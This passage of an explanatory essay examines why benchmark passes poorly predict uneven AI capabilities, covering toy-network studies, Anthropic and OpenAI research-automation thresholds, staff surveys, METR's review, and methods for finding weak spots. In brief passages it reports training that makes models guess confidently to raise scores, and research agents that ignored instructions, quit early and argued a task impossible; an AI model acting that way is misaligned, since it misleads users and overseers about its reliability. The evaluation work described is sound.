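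When r = 1 and both bars are at zero in the small model, a pass on the covered task guarantees the uncovered skill. If training then raises every system's score on the covered task by one standard deviation and leaves the uncovered skill unchanged, the share that passes rises from 50% to 84%. Still only 50% have the uncovered skill, so the chance that a passing system has it falls from 1 to 0.59. If training raises the covered scores by two standard deviations, that chance falls to 0.51, and a pass is almost no evidence of the uncovered skill.

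The dip on medium problems in *PhysElite* is one piece of evidence for the effect. *PhysElite* attributes it to training on Olympiad competition problems, which improved the models' results on the hard problems but left them less familiar with the medium ones, which were drawn from everyday practice. This explanation is plausible, but developers of closed models seldom publish their training data, so it remains an inference from the scores. The medium problems may have been harder for models for some other reason.

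*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) questions the reported gains. Some comparisons gave the new model more attempts or more computing power than the old one, and some benchmarks contained problems that the model might have seen in training. When the researchers made the comparisons fair and excluded those problems, several well-known gains shrank substantially or disappeared. They also found that training could make a model guess confidently where it had previously declined to answer. That would raise its score on a test that does not penalise wrong answers, but make it worse for a user who needs to know when it is unsure.

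However, the same researchers found that training with automatic scoring remains effective, so some of the improvement is real. The set of tasks that a program can score is also growing. *CAPE* (2025) describes work by Su and colleagues in medicine, chemistry, economics and education. They found that different models largely agreed on whether an answer was correct when an expert had written a reference answer, and that a fairly small model could do the scoring. As developers train on more kinds of task, the difference between covered and uncovered tasks should shrink.

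It will not disappear for tasks that have no agreed answer, such as deciding what to tell an anxious patient. Training could also improve skills it does not directly target, raising them along with the targeted ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that automatically scored training may increase jaggedness, but they do not test this. The mechanism is credible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Measuring it would require pairs of tasks that are equally hard for people and differ mainly in how easy they are to score.

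### A network that learned part of the layer below

Gaps in lower levels are hard to study in a large language model, because nobody knows exactly which simpler skills a task requires or what the model learned in training. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training small neural networks on an invented task with two layers.

In each round, a network receives a board of four records, each of which places a weight in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer is to predict what kind of board comes next, which depends only on the first slot. A low total there turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a total in between leaves it unchanged. The switch's position determines how likely the next board is to be low, middling or high. To predict well, a network therefore has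 to estimate the first slot's total and retain information from earlier boards.

Tsiokos trained networks only to predict the next board and then examined what they had learned about the totals. He used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's internal state. Before training, a probe could read the first slot's total on 26–37% of boards, and afterwards on 97–98%. For the other four slots, it fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. When Tsiokos changed the task so that the prediction could depend on any of the slots, the probes could read all five totals on 88–95% of boards. (That version also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a matched comparison would be.)

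The task illustrates a gap below the level. A person who has learned to total the first slot can also total the third, because addition is the same wherever the weights are. The level descriptor "can total the weights in each slot and use them to predict the next board" would therefore naturally describe any person who predicts well, but for these networks a good prediction was evidence about only one of the five totals.

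The networks' predictions were also uneven in ways that the average error did not show. On ordinary sequences of boards, the average error was far below the limit Tsiokos had set. On sequences he constructed to test the networks' memory, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25 in the worst cases, which is worse than the 0.19 for a predictor that knows the current board but ignores history. In a later study, he checked the networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. Three networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of them (at most 1.3%), and nearly all the mistakes were close to the cutoffs between low, middling and high. An examiner who picked a hundred boards at random might well have found no mistakes.

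Some networks also learned to output the five totals, and often got the first slot's category right in that output but wrong in the prediction. When Tsiokos connected the output to the part of the network that made the prediction, mistakes fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. So passing the lower task on its own would not have shown that a network could use that skill in the upper one.

Further training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took networks that computed every total correctly and continued to train them only on the prediction. After one update, three such networks got all five totals right on 13, 2 and 11 of 128 sample boards. When he kept rewarding correct totals as well, the skill largely survived. If something similar happens in large models, a system that passed the lower level last year may fail it after a year of training on harder tasks.

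That is a large "if", because these networks have about 40,000 parameters, Tsiokos trained only three in most conditions, and all the experiments used the same family of tasks. The study is a preprint by a single author, who designed the task to test an idea from his own theory. A probe also measures how easily a simple classifier can read a quantity, which is not quite the same as whether the network could compute it. A more flexible probe could still read the other four totals on about 38% of boards after training, down from about 60%. Tsiokos himself says it still has to be tested whether larger systems behave the same way. The experiment does establish that a network can learn a higher skill without learning all of a lower one, and that a low average error does not prove it has learned all of the lower one.

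### Does a strong general factor make gaps rare?

One objection is that language models' benchmark scores share a strong general factor, so a model that does well on the covered tasks should rarely do badly on the uncovered ones.

The objection holds for a buyer choosing between two models, since the one with the better general score is usually more likely to have an untested skill. A general factor also makes a comfortable pass more informative than a narrow one. If r = 1 and the untested skill's bar is one standard deviation higher, a system that scores more than one standard deviation above average on the tested task certainly has the other skill. As systems improve, more of them will clear such bars.

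Some pairs of tasks can be weakly correlated even when the average correlation is strong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying correlated at 0.11. If these correlations were values of r in the small model, the chance that a system that passed a test of one skill also had the second would be 0.72 at the average correlation, 0.88 for the most similar pair and 0.54 for the least similar. Even at a correlation of 0.88, roughly the average behind Krakauer's 90% general factor, the chance would be 0.84, so about one in six systems that passed would lack the second skill.

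Nor does the general factor say where the bars are. A weakness that every model shares hardly affects it.

The studies also measure correlations between tasks that already have benchmarks. The level inference depends on the correlation between covered and uncovered tasks, and if the uncovered tasks are hard to score, these studies have mostly left them out. The results on less usual tasks are not very reassuring. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 for their visual puzzles, in only ten models. At that correlation, a pass in the small model would raise the chance of the other skill from 0.50 to 0.53.

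## What happens when a level is described as a job?

Some AI companies describe levels of AI capability as jobs, such as an entry-level researcher or a research intern. A job title is a short level descriptor that covers many abilities. An employer who hires someone based on a programming test and an interview assumes the person can also tell when a project is going badly and ask a colleague for help. AI agents (models that use software and work through many steps on their own) can now do much of the engineering in AI research, but they have been far worse at the judgement the job also needs. A company may still be able to automate a large part of the job if its staff supply that judgement.

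### An entry-level researcher and an intern

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. An earlier version had a single threshold for AI research, which a model reached if it could either "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In March 2025, Anthropic made these into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

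The two thresholds need different kinds of evidence. Showing that a model can do a researcher's whole job requires evidence about many skills, most of which no test covers. A company could in principle measure faster progress without knowing which skills caused it.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published with the model in November 2025, Anthropic interpreted the AI R&D-4 threshold as requiring reliable work over long periods. A model that could do most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks would not meet it, since Anthropic did not infer from those tasks that the model could do the whole job.

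The wording has since changed. In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to "fully automate the activities needed for R&D in key domains". METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The new wording names activities instead of a job and includes fields other than AI. But Anthropic's main evidence was still about its own entry-level researchers, and the company treated AI research as an early proxy for the other fields.

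This is a level inference on a larger scale. It assumes that a model that cannot yet automate AI research cannot automate research in other fields either, such as biological weapons. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly, preferably with evidence comparing the fields.

OpenAI used a different job title when it announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI bases the claim on its own measurements but gives no threshold for meeting the definition.

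OpenAI's definition of an intern is much narrower than the job title. Human interns often have to work out what a vague request means, and they are expected to know more by the end of the summer than at the start. Readers who saw only the word "intern" might assume that OpenAI's definition requires both, but it requires neither. They might also wrongly treat the level as similar to Anthropic's threshold, since both jobs are near the bottom of a research career. An agent that needs a person to define every task could meet OpenAI's definition and still be far from replacing the entry-level researcher in Anthropic's threshold.

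### When the tasks no longer settle the question

Anthropic used its task suites mainly to show that models had not reached AI R&D-4. If a model cannot do tasks that every entry-level researcher must be able to do, it cannot do the job, however uneven its skills are. This reasoning works only while models fail, because a model that passes might still be unable to do the rest of the job. Anthropic planned to look more closely at any model that passed.

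Opus 4.5 narrowly passed, scoring 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6 on a suite based partly on scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 met the threshold on most tasks in a second suite. One task was to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best attempt, with experimental software, made it 427 times faster.

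The same model solved an average of only 21 of 45 software problems that should take an engineer more than an hour, just short of the half that Anthropic required for a lower threshold. Faulty problems in the benchmark may explain some of these failures, but the model seems to have a gap in its abilities below the higher level.

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests could no longer help rule out AI R&D-4, and relied mainly on a survey of its technical staff. It had also surveyed staff about Opus 4.5, and did so again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The result for Mythos Preview appears in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

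| Model | Who answered | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | None thought so, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 people, including some in infrastructure and maintenance | At first, 2 thought it already could, 3 thought it likely within three months and 11 thought it unlikely |
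| Mythos Preview | 18 people | 1 thought it already could |

Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement after three months of improvements to its tools and its scaffolding, the software that organises its work. It then contacted the five people who gave the more positive answers and reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore counted nobody as believing that the model met the threshold.

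Staff can judge a model on parts of the job that no test task covers. The respondents for Opus 4.5 each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. This comes close to checking directly whether results on test tasks extrapolate to the whole job, which testers can rarely do. The respondents found that the model excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked an employee's understanding of the overall goal. Anthropic expected that it would not investigate, communicate and collaborate as a junior researcher could, and that it would lose coherence over several weeks.

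The complaints about Opus 4.6 were more specific:

- It had trouble managing a week-long task with the usual ambiguities.
- It did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs.
- It lacked the taste to find simple solutions.
- It struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new.
- It missed the implications of changes that automated tests did not cover.
- It lost track of context in large codebases.

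Several respondents nevertheless thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job. With some help, it sometimes took less than a day to finish a task that would take an entry-level researcher a week. A person who worked that fast would probably not stay entry-level for long, but these respondents thought that getting the model to do the job would take significant further work.

### How a staff survey can mislead

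METR thought the survey about Opus 4.6 gave little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even sixteen such answers could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

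The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its opening described the survey as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required Anthropic's next level of safeguards. The table with the key question had a heading about capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see within three months. METR thought both could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. In METR's view, the accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question.

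Some of the five did seem confused. They had said that the model could replace a researcher, but also that it probably could not handle a week-long task even with help, or that it barely made them more productive. NAEP's descriptors caused similar trouble when a judge could not tell a "simple" problem from a "routine" one. A job title is even vaguer, because each respondent has to decide what the job includes.

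The choice of respondents creates another problem. Heavy users know the model best, but they may use it heavily because their own work is unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic surveyed a broader group about Opus 4.6. But people who rarely use a model are poorly placed to guess what it could do with better software. METR, which has run trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, doubted that even regular users give well-calibrated answers.

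METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR's review was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic allowed criticism of its main evidence to appear unredacted.

The staff surveys have become less reassuring with newer models. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another set of notes on that model's system card, records that the model did too well on all of Anthropic's task-based tests of automated research for them to remain useful, and that Anthropic was less confident than ever before in ruling the capability out.

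Anthropic partly avoided having to decide whether a model had reached AI R&D-4. A model at that level would require a report arguing that the risk from it pursuing misaligned goals was acceptable. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing such a report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it had reached the level. This seems sensible when writing an unnecessary report would do much less harm than misjudging the level. The same approach would be harder to apply to a safeguard that delays a model's release.

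### Agents that could do the engineering

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI agents can have engineering skill without the rest of a researcher's skills. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that works on tables.

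Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for running experiments. It could search the web and delegate work to other agents. The agents had to write papers good enough for a top conference, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

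| Part of a researcher's work | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical obstacle but one |
| Reading the literature | Impressed the original authors, but made shallow use of it in the papers |
| First ideas | Proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own early ones |
| Choosing data and experiments | Relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic data |
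| Using criticism | Added caveats and made narrower claims |
| Abandoning a failing approach | Made small changes but never started again |
| Managing resources | Left more than half the model budget unspent |
| Following instructions | Cut exploration short and exceeded the page limit |

The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline, and then argued that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

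Other AI agents had pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, yet the agents did not rethink their projects. This reviewer might have rejected any paper, since the experiment included no good ones to test this. If it could recognise a bad paper, the agents had sound criticism but could not use it, much as Tsiokos's small networks sometimes computed a total correctly and then made a prediction that conflicted with it.

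The experiment also shows how hard it is to guess an agent's strengths and weaknesses. Twelve of Kirgis's collaborators made predictions before seeing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and seven of eleven expected them to cherry-pick results. Neither happened, and the agents were notably honest about failed experiments. Most collaborators correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts and format their papers badly. These forecasts are weaker evidence than the views of staff who had used a model, but they came from people who work on AI research, evaluation and policy.

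Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real data set of the right kind, which Opus had used only at the end, but it also produced no novel contribution. The agents' problems were therefore probably not specific to one model or one set of tools.

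Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. They had also spent months on their own answers, and some were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several leaders of the project are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest models, because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

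The comparison with a job is also difficult because the study had no human baseline. Few entry-level researchers could write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days, so the two rejections do not show that the agents were below entry level. Some individual failures are more informative. A new researcher might easily miss a flaw in an experiment, but would be unlikely to exceed the page limit after being told what it was, or to declare a project finished seven hours early just after another rejection.

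OpenAI's own data cover shorter tasks and a wider range of users. The company used an AI classifier to judge sessions in which its researchers had delegated work to agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the several days' work in the definition of an intern.

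That does not contradict OpenAI's claim, because its intern works under human direction. An intervention may also have been a quick correction that the agent didn't need. But the result shows that a success rate alone can give the agent too much credit when a person has helped it. The figures also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the ones that need the most judgement.

### When people fill the gaps

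A person usually needs most of a job's skills because colleagues cannot keep doing the missing parts for them. With an AI agent, a company can instead have a researcher choose the research question and give the agent almost everything else. The company could then automate much of the job even though no agent could do all of it.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

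In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, so in roughly two-thirds it collaborated under a person's close direction. None of the work was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* illustrates how demanding AL5 is: the system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

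The index's obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from records such as Slack messages. A model might overestimate the AI's share of the work or miss decisions that people made in conversation. Outside evaluators may eventually be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to its employees'.

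Even if the ratings are right, doing 26% of the work is not the same as replacing 26% of the researchers. People still chose and supervised the tasks, and the index does not show how much time that took. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, published the following month, Anthropic judged the model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Both findings can be true, because the 26% figure describes how the company divides its work, while the system card's judgment is about what a model could do by itself.

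How much a company gains from this division depends on the work left to people. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall speed-up as:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original working time that still runs at human speed, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest 50 times faster, the whole process is about 8.5 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the process could be at most 10 times faster. If checking the agents' output doubled the time people needed, that limit would fall to 5.

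The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It also describes an Anthropic scenario in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 while still deciding what to do. If people did all of that work before, they would be left with at most 1% of it. The skills AI lacks would then have to account for very little of the working time, or AI would have to acquire most of them. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

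Models may be gaining some of the judgement they lacked. Gentic.news, summarising an essay that Anthropic published in June 2026, reports a comparison of people's and models' choices of what to do next in a research session. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is part of research judgement, but the test does not show whether a model would abandon a project that had been going wrong for days.

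According to the same summary, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026. Kirgis and colleagues note that an AI model judged success in the open-ended sessions Anthropic cites. A session in a coding tool is also usually much less work than a research paper, so this result and the two rejections can both be right. Neither is a good estimate of how the model would do in the other setting.

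The possibility that people will fill the gaps in a model's abilities matters most when a threshold is meant to warn of danger. METR describes a company in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. No model at this company could fully replace a researcher, yet AI progress could still accelerate enough to cause the harms that Anthropic's threshold was meant to anticipate. A threshold that requires a model to do the whole job could therefore warn too late, even if evaluators correctly judged that no model had reached it.

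## Can a better choice of tasks make up for unevenness?

A better choice of tasks can make evaluators less reliant on the assumption that skills go together. They can test every component of a level descriptor, draw components at random from a complete list, search for a system's weak spots, or set whole jobs that need many skills at once. Each approach gives better evidence than a handful of convenient tasks, but each tends to miss components that are hard to write or score tasks for. Evaluators can also measure how inaccurate the level inference is by hiding some results and predicting them from the rest.

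### Testing every component

A blueprint is a table of a descriptor's components that shows how many tasks in the suite test each one. To make one, an evaluator splits the descriptor into components, matches tasks to them, writes new tasks where there are none, and lists whatever is still untested. Suppose the descriptor is "can handle customers' complaints for an online shop", and that a system passes a component if it succeeds at 90% or more of its tasks. An invented system might have these results:

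| Component | Tasks in the suite | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what the customer is complaining about | 50 | 96% |
| Find the order in the shop's records | 50 | 94% |
| Apply the refund policy | 50 | 92% |
| Calculate a partial refund | 50 | 98% |
| Write a polite reply | 50 | 94% |
| Reply in the customer's language | 50 | 90% |
| Ask for missing information | 0 | untested |
| Recognise a false claim | 0 | untested |
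| Refer unusual cases to a manager | 0 | untested |
| Follow a complaint over several weeks | 0 | untested |

The suite covers six of the ten components, and the system passes all six. In the small statistical model used earlier, where half of all test takers have each skill and tests are perfect, someone with six of the skills has a 0.64 chance of having the other four if skills correlate at 0.5, and a 0.06 chance if skills are unrelated. If the system passed two more components, the chance of having the remaining two would be 0.82 or 0.25, respectively. An evaluator who reports "passes six of ten components, four untested" does not need to know the correlation.

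Testing more components takes more work, and the missing ones usually take the most. The six in the table took 300 tasks with fairly definite answers. To test whether the system asks for missing information, someone has to play a customer who can supply it. Testing whether it can follow a complaint over several weeks takes that long, unless the evaluator simulates the passage of time. Even a large testing programme can have too few tasks. When Sugrue and her co-authors made what amounts to a blueprint of NAEP's mathematics test, more than half of the specific components had too few to analyse.

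Each component is also a small descriptor. "Apply the refund policy" covers clear policies, badly written ones and ones that contradict each other, and fifty tasks will sample only some of these. The evaluator still has to generalize from the sample, but over a much narrower range of tasks.

A more serious problem is that people write the list. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, warns that categories derived from human populations can group essentially different things under one ability only because they correlate in people. Most people would probably list "repeat a string of digits" as one component, but the models that Hou and colleagues tested were much better at repeating nine digits forwards than three backwards. Hernández-Orallo also notes that job tests check some skills and take many others for granted, such as understanding an order from the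 boss. A blueprint based on a human job description will leave those skills out, even though an AI system may lack them.

Software may help find what a benchmark leaves out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate concepts. The method checks which concepts a benchmark's questions activate, and can identify core concepts that are within the benchmark's scope but get too little coverage. The researchers tried it on five open models and more than a dozen benchmarks. It needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models rarely have.

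### Drawing components at random

If a complete list of components exists, an evaluator can draw some at random and use statistics in place of skill co-occurrence. Suppose that a system would fail a share p of the components on a long list. The chance that it passes n randomly drawn components is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

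| Components drawn, all passed | Share of the list that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So a system that passes 30 out of 30 could still fail up to about a tenth of the list. With one failure in 30, the bound rises to about 15%. To get a 5% bound, an evaluator has to draw 59 components if the system passes them all, or 93 if it fails one.

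These bounds hold whether or not the system's skills are correlated. A system with half the listed skills, all unrelated to each other, would almost never pass 59 random draws in a row. But the bounds don't show which components fail. A failing 5% could be all trivial skills or could include recognising a false claim. If users need some components more often, the evaluator can draw those with a higher probability, and the bound then applies to the tasks users bring.

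A suitable list of tasks is hard to get. The best candidates are occupational databases such as O*NET, in which the US Department of Labor describes the tasks of each occupation and rates their importance and frequency. O*NET has more than 1,000 occupational titles, and ESCO, a European counterpart, covers about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills. But these databases were written for readers who already know what any worker can do. They also have no natural unit for counting tasks. If one broad task were split into five narrow ones, "95% of the tasks" would mean something different.

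Researchers who start from such lists usually test only part of them. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with 30 tasks each. Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and matched them to O*NET's task lists, so that the benchmark would cover most of the activities in each occupation. They did not draw the tasks at random. Even if they had, a model that passed all 30 might still fail almost a tenth of the occupation's tasks. The set that experts graded has only five tasks per occupation, so that figure would rise to 45%.

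In a larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's work on more than 6,000 tasks drawn from O*NET. From over 60,000 evaluations, they found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This gives some reassurance that progress on sampled tasks reflects progress on others. But a model can improve at everything and still be far worse at some tasks than at others, and the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt.

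Evaluators seldom leave out tasks at random. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to test AI on freelance projects. They found O*NET a poor match for freelance work and started from the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They ruled out 21 categories, including work that takes a long time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final projects came from 23 of the remaining 43. Perfect results in all 23 would provide no statistical evidence about the 21 excluded categories, because those had no chance of selection.

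A system can also pass a component once without having the skill. As with the success rates in Irregular's method, 30 passes at one attempt each cannot distinguish a system that always fails on 9.5% of components from one that fails 9.5% of the time on all of them. Showing with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time on one component takes 59 passes on that component, so doing this for 59 components would take 3,481 passes. The tasks would also need varied wording.

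### Looking for weaknesses on purpose

An evaluator who suspects gaps can search for them. Some recent methods regroup the questions in an existing benchmark, so that an average no longer hides a weak group. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do this in four stages:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires.
2. A second program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar skills.
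3. A clustering program divides the questions into groups, and divides those into smaller groups, until it has built a tree.
4. A language model writes a description of the skill that each group has in common.

EvalTree then checks whether the model's success rate in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic operations, the search continues down the tree until it reaches the part of algebra where the model is weak. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of questions that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

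TIDE, a newer method, groups questions partly by how models perform on them. A language model suggests several ways of dividing the questions, and a program keeps the division that best separates questions by the models' actual results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, found large differences between models with almost the same average:

| Models compared | Benchmark | Overall gap | Largest gap found |
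|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 1.0 points | 19.1 points, on anatomical structures |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | DROP, reading comprehension | 0.7 points | 41.2 points, on calculations with large numbers |

In the second comparison, the newer model was worse than the older one at large numbers. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this.

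Some of these gaps may be luck. The two anatomy scores, 81.0% and 61.9%, match 17 and 13 correct answers out of 21, so the 19-point gap may be a difference of only four questions. A gap of 41.2 points matches seven questions out of 17, which is harder to attribute to chance. But it was the largest of several gaps, and any search through many small groups will turn up some bad results. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and an evaluator divided 2,000 questions into 100 groups of 20, about three groups would score 60% or lower by chance alone. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for running so many tests.

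The remedy is to look for weaknesses in one set of questions and confirm them in another. Chen and colleagues built their trees from half of each benchmark and checked them on the other half. Each model's weak groups fell in a similar order in both halves, with correlations of 0.70 to 1.00. For EvalTree's weak groups, the correlations ranged from −0.87 to 1.00, though these figures come from Chen and colleagues, who developed a rival method. They also sorted questions from one knowledge benchmark using the tree built from another. Each model still scored 1.6 to 11.7 points lower in the weak groups than on average. The weaknesses were therefore partly real, but much smaller than the most striking gaps.

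An apparent weakness can also come from how answers are scored. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low in a group of questions about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer weaker models that complied over stronger ones that refused.

Regrouping a benchmark's questions cannot reveal a weakness that none of them test, so other methods generate new tasks. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used one model as a "scientist" to invent tasks for a second model, the "subject". The scientist receives a selection of earlier tasks, proposes a new kind of task with a way to score it, discards the proposal if it is too similar to an old one, and records how the subject performs. With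 GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new kinds of task at about $0.10 each.

The search found gaps of the sort that a level descriptor would hide. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but made a mistake in a sequence of three arithmetic operations. When it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog". GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current models may well not share these failures, but the method can be repeated cheaply on any new model.

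Human reviewers judged 92.2% of a sample of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less so on very difficult tasks. But one of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views of it, and answered that it was a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5. It did not mention anything beneath the pyramid to account for the other 2 units. If a model also writes and marks the tasks, its blind spots may go undetected.

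A search also gives no upper bound on the weaknesses it missed, because its tasks are not a random sample from a list. About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for recurring types of failure, also reports a much wider range of failures than fixed benchmarks reveal. Finding a weakness refutes the claim that a system has the whole level, but a search that finds none supports the claim only to the extent that it was thorough.

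Weaknesses in older models can help an evaluator choose tasks for a new one. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, grouped difficult benchmark questions mainly by which of 18 models failed them. He then left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of questions to rank the groups by how weak the omitted model was in each. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the ranking correlated at 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.34 for 50 questions chosen at random. With 100 questions, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.54, and spreading the questions across the original benchmarks did about as well, at 0.76. The method is mostly useful when an evaluator can ask only a few questions.

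### Setting the whole job

Testing components separately does not show that a system can use them together. Suppose a job has ten steps and the system succeeds at each of them 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent, it completes the whole job about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The figure would be 95% if all its mistakes fell on the same attempts, and 50% if no attempt contained more than one. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes could do better. The results for the separate steps don't show which of these is the case, so the evaluator has to test the system on the whole job.

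If a system completes a job, that is strong evidence that it can combine the skills the job required. It is weaker evidence about other combinations, and ten skills taken five at a time can be combined in 252 ways. Failures are harder to interpret, because a 60% success rate could come from ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, or from nine that always succeed and one that succeeds 60% of the time.

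GDPval shows that a small weakness can make a model lose on a whole task. Its tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then instructed it to check its work, including by viewing the finished pages as images, and made some improvements to its software. Black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and the instructions raised the share of comparisons it won by five percentage points. Someone who knew only that GPT-5 had failed an accounting task might have blamed its accounting when the problem was formatting.

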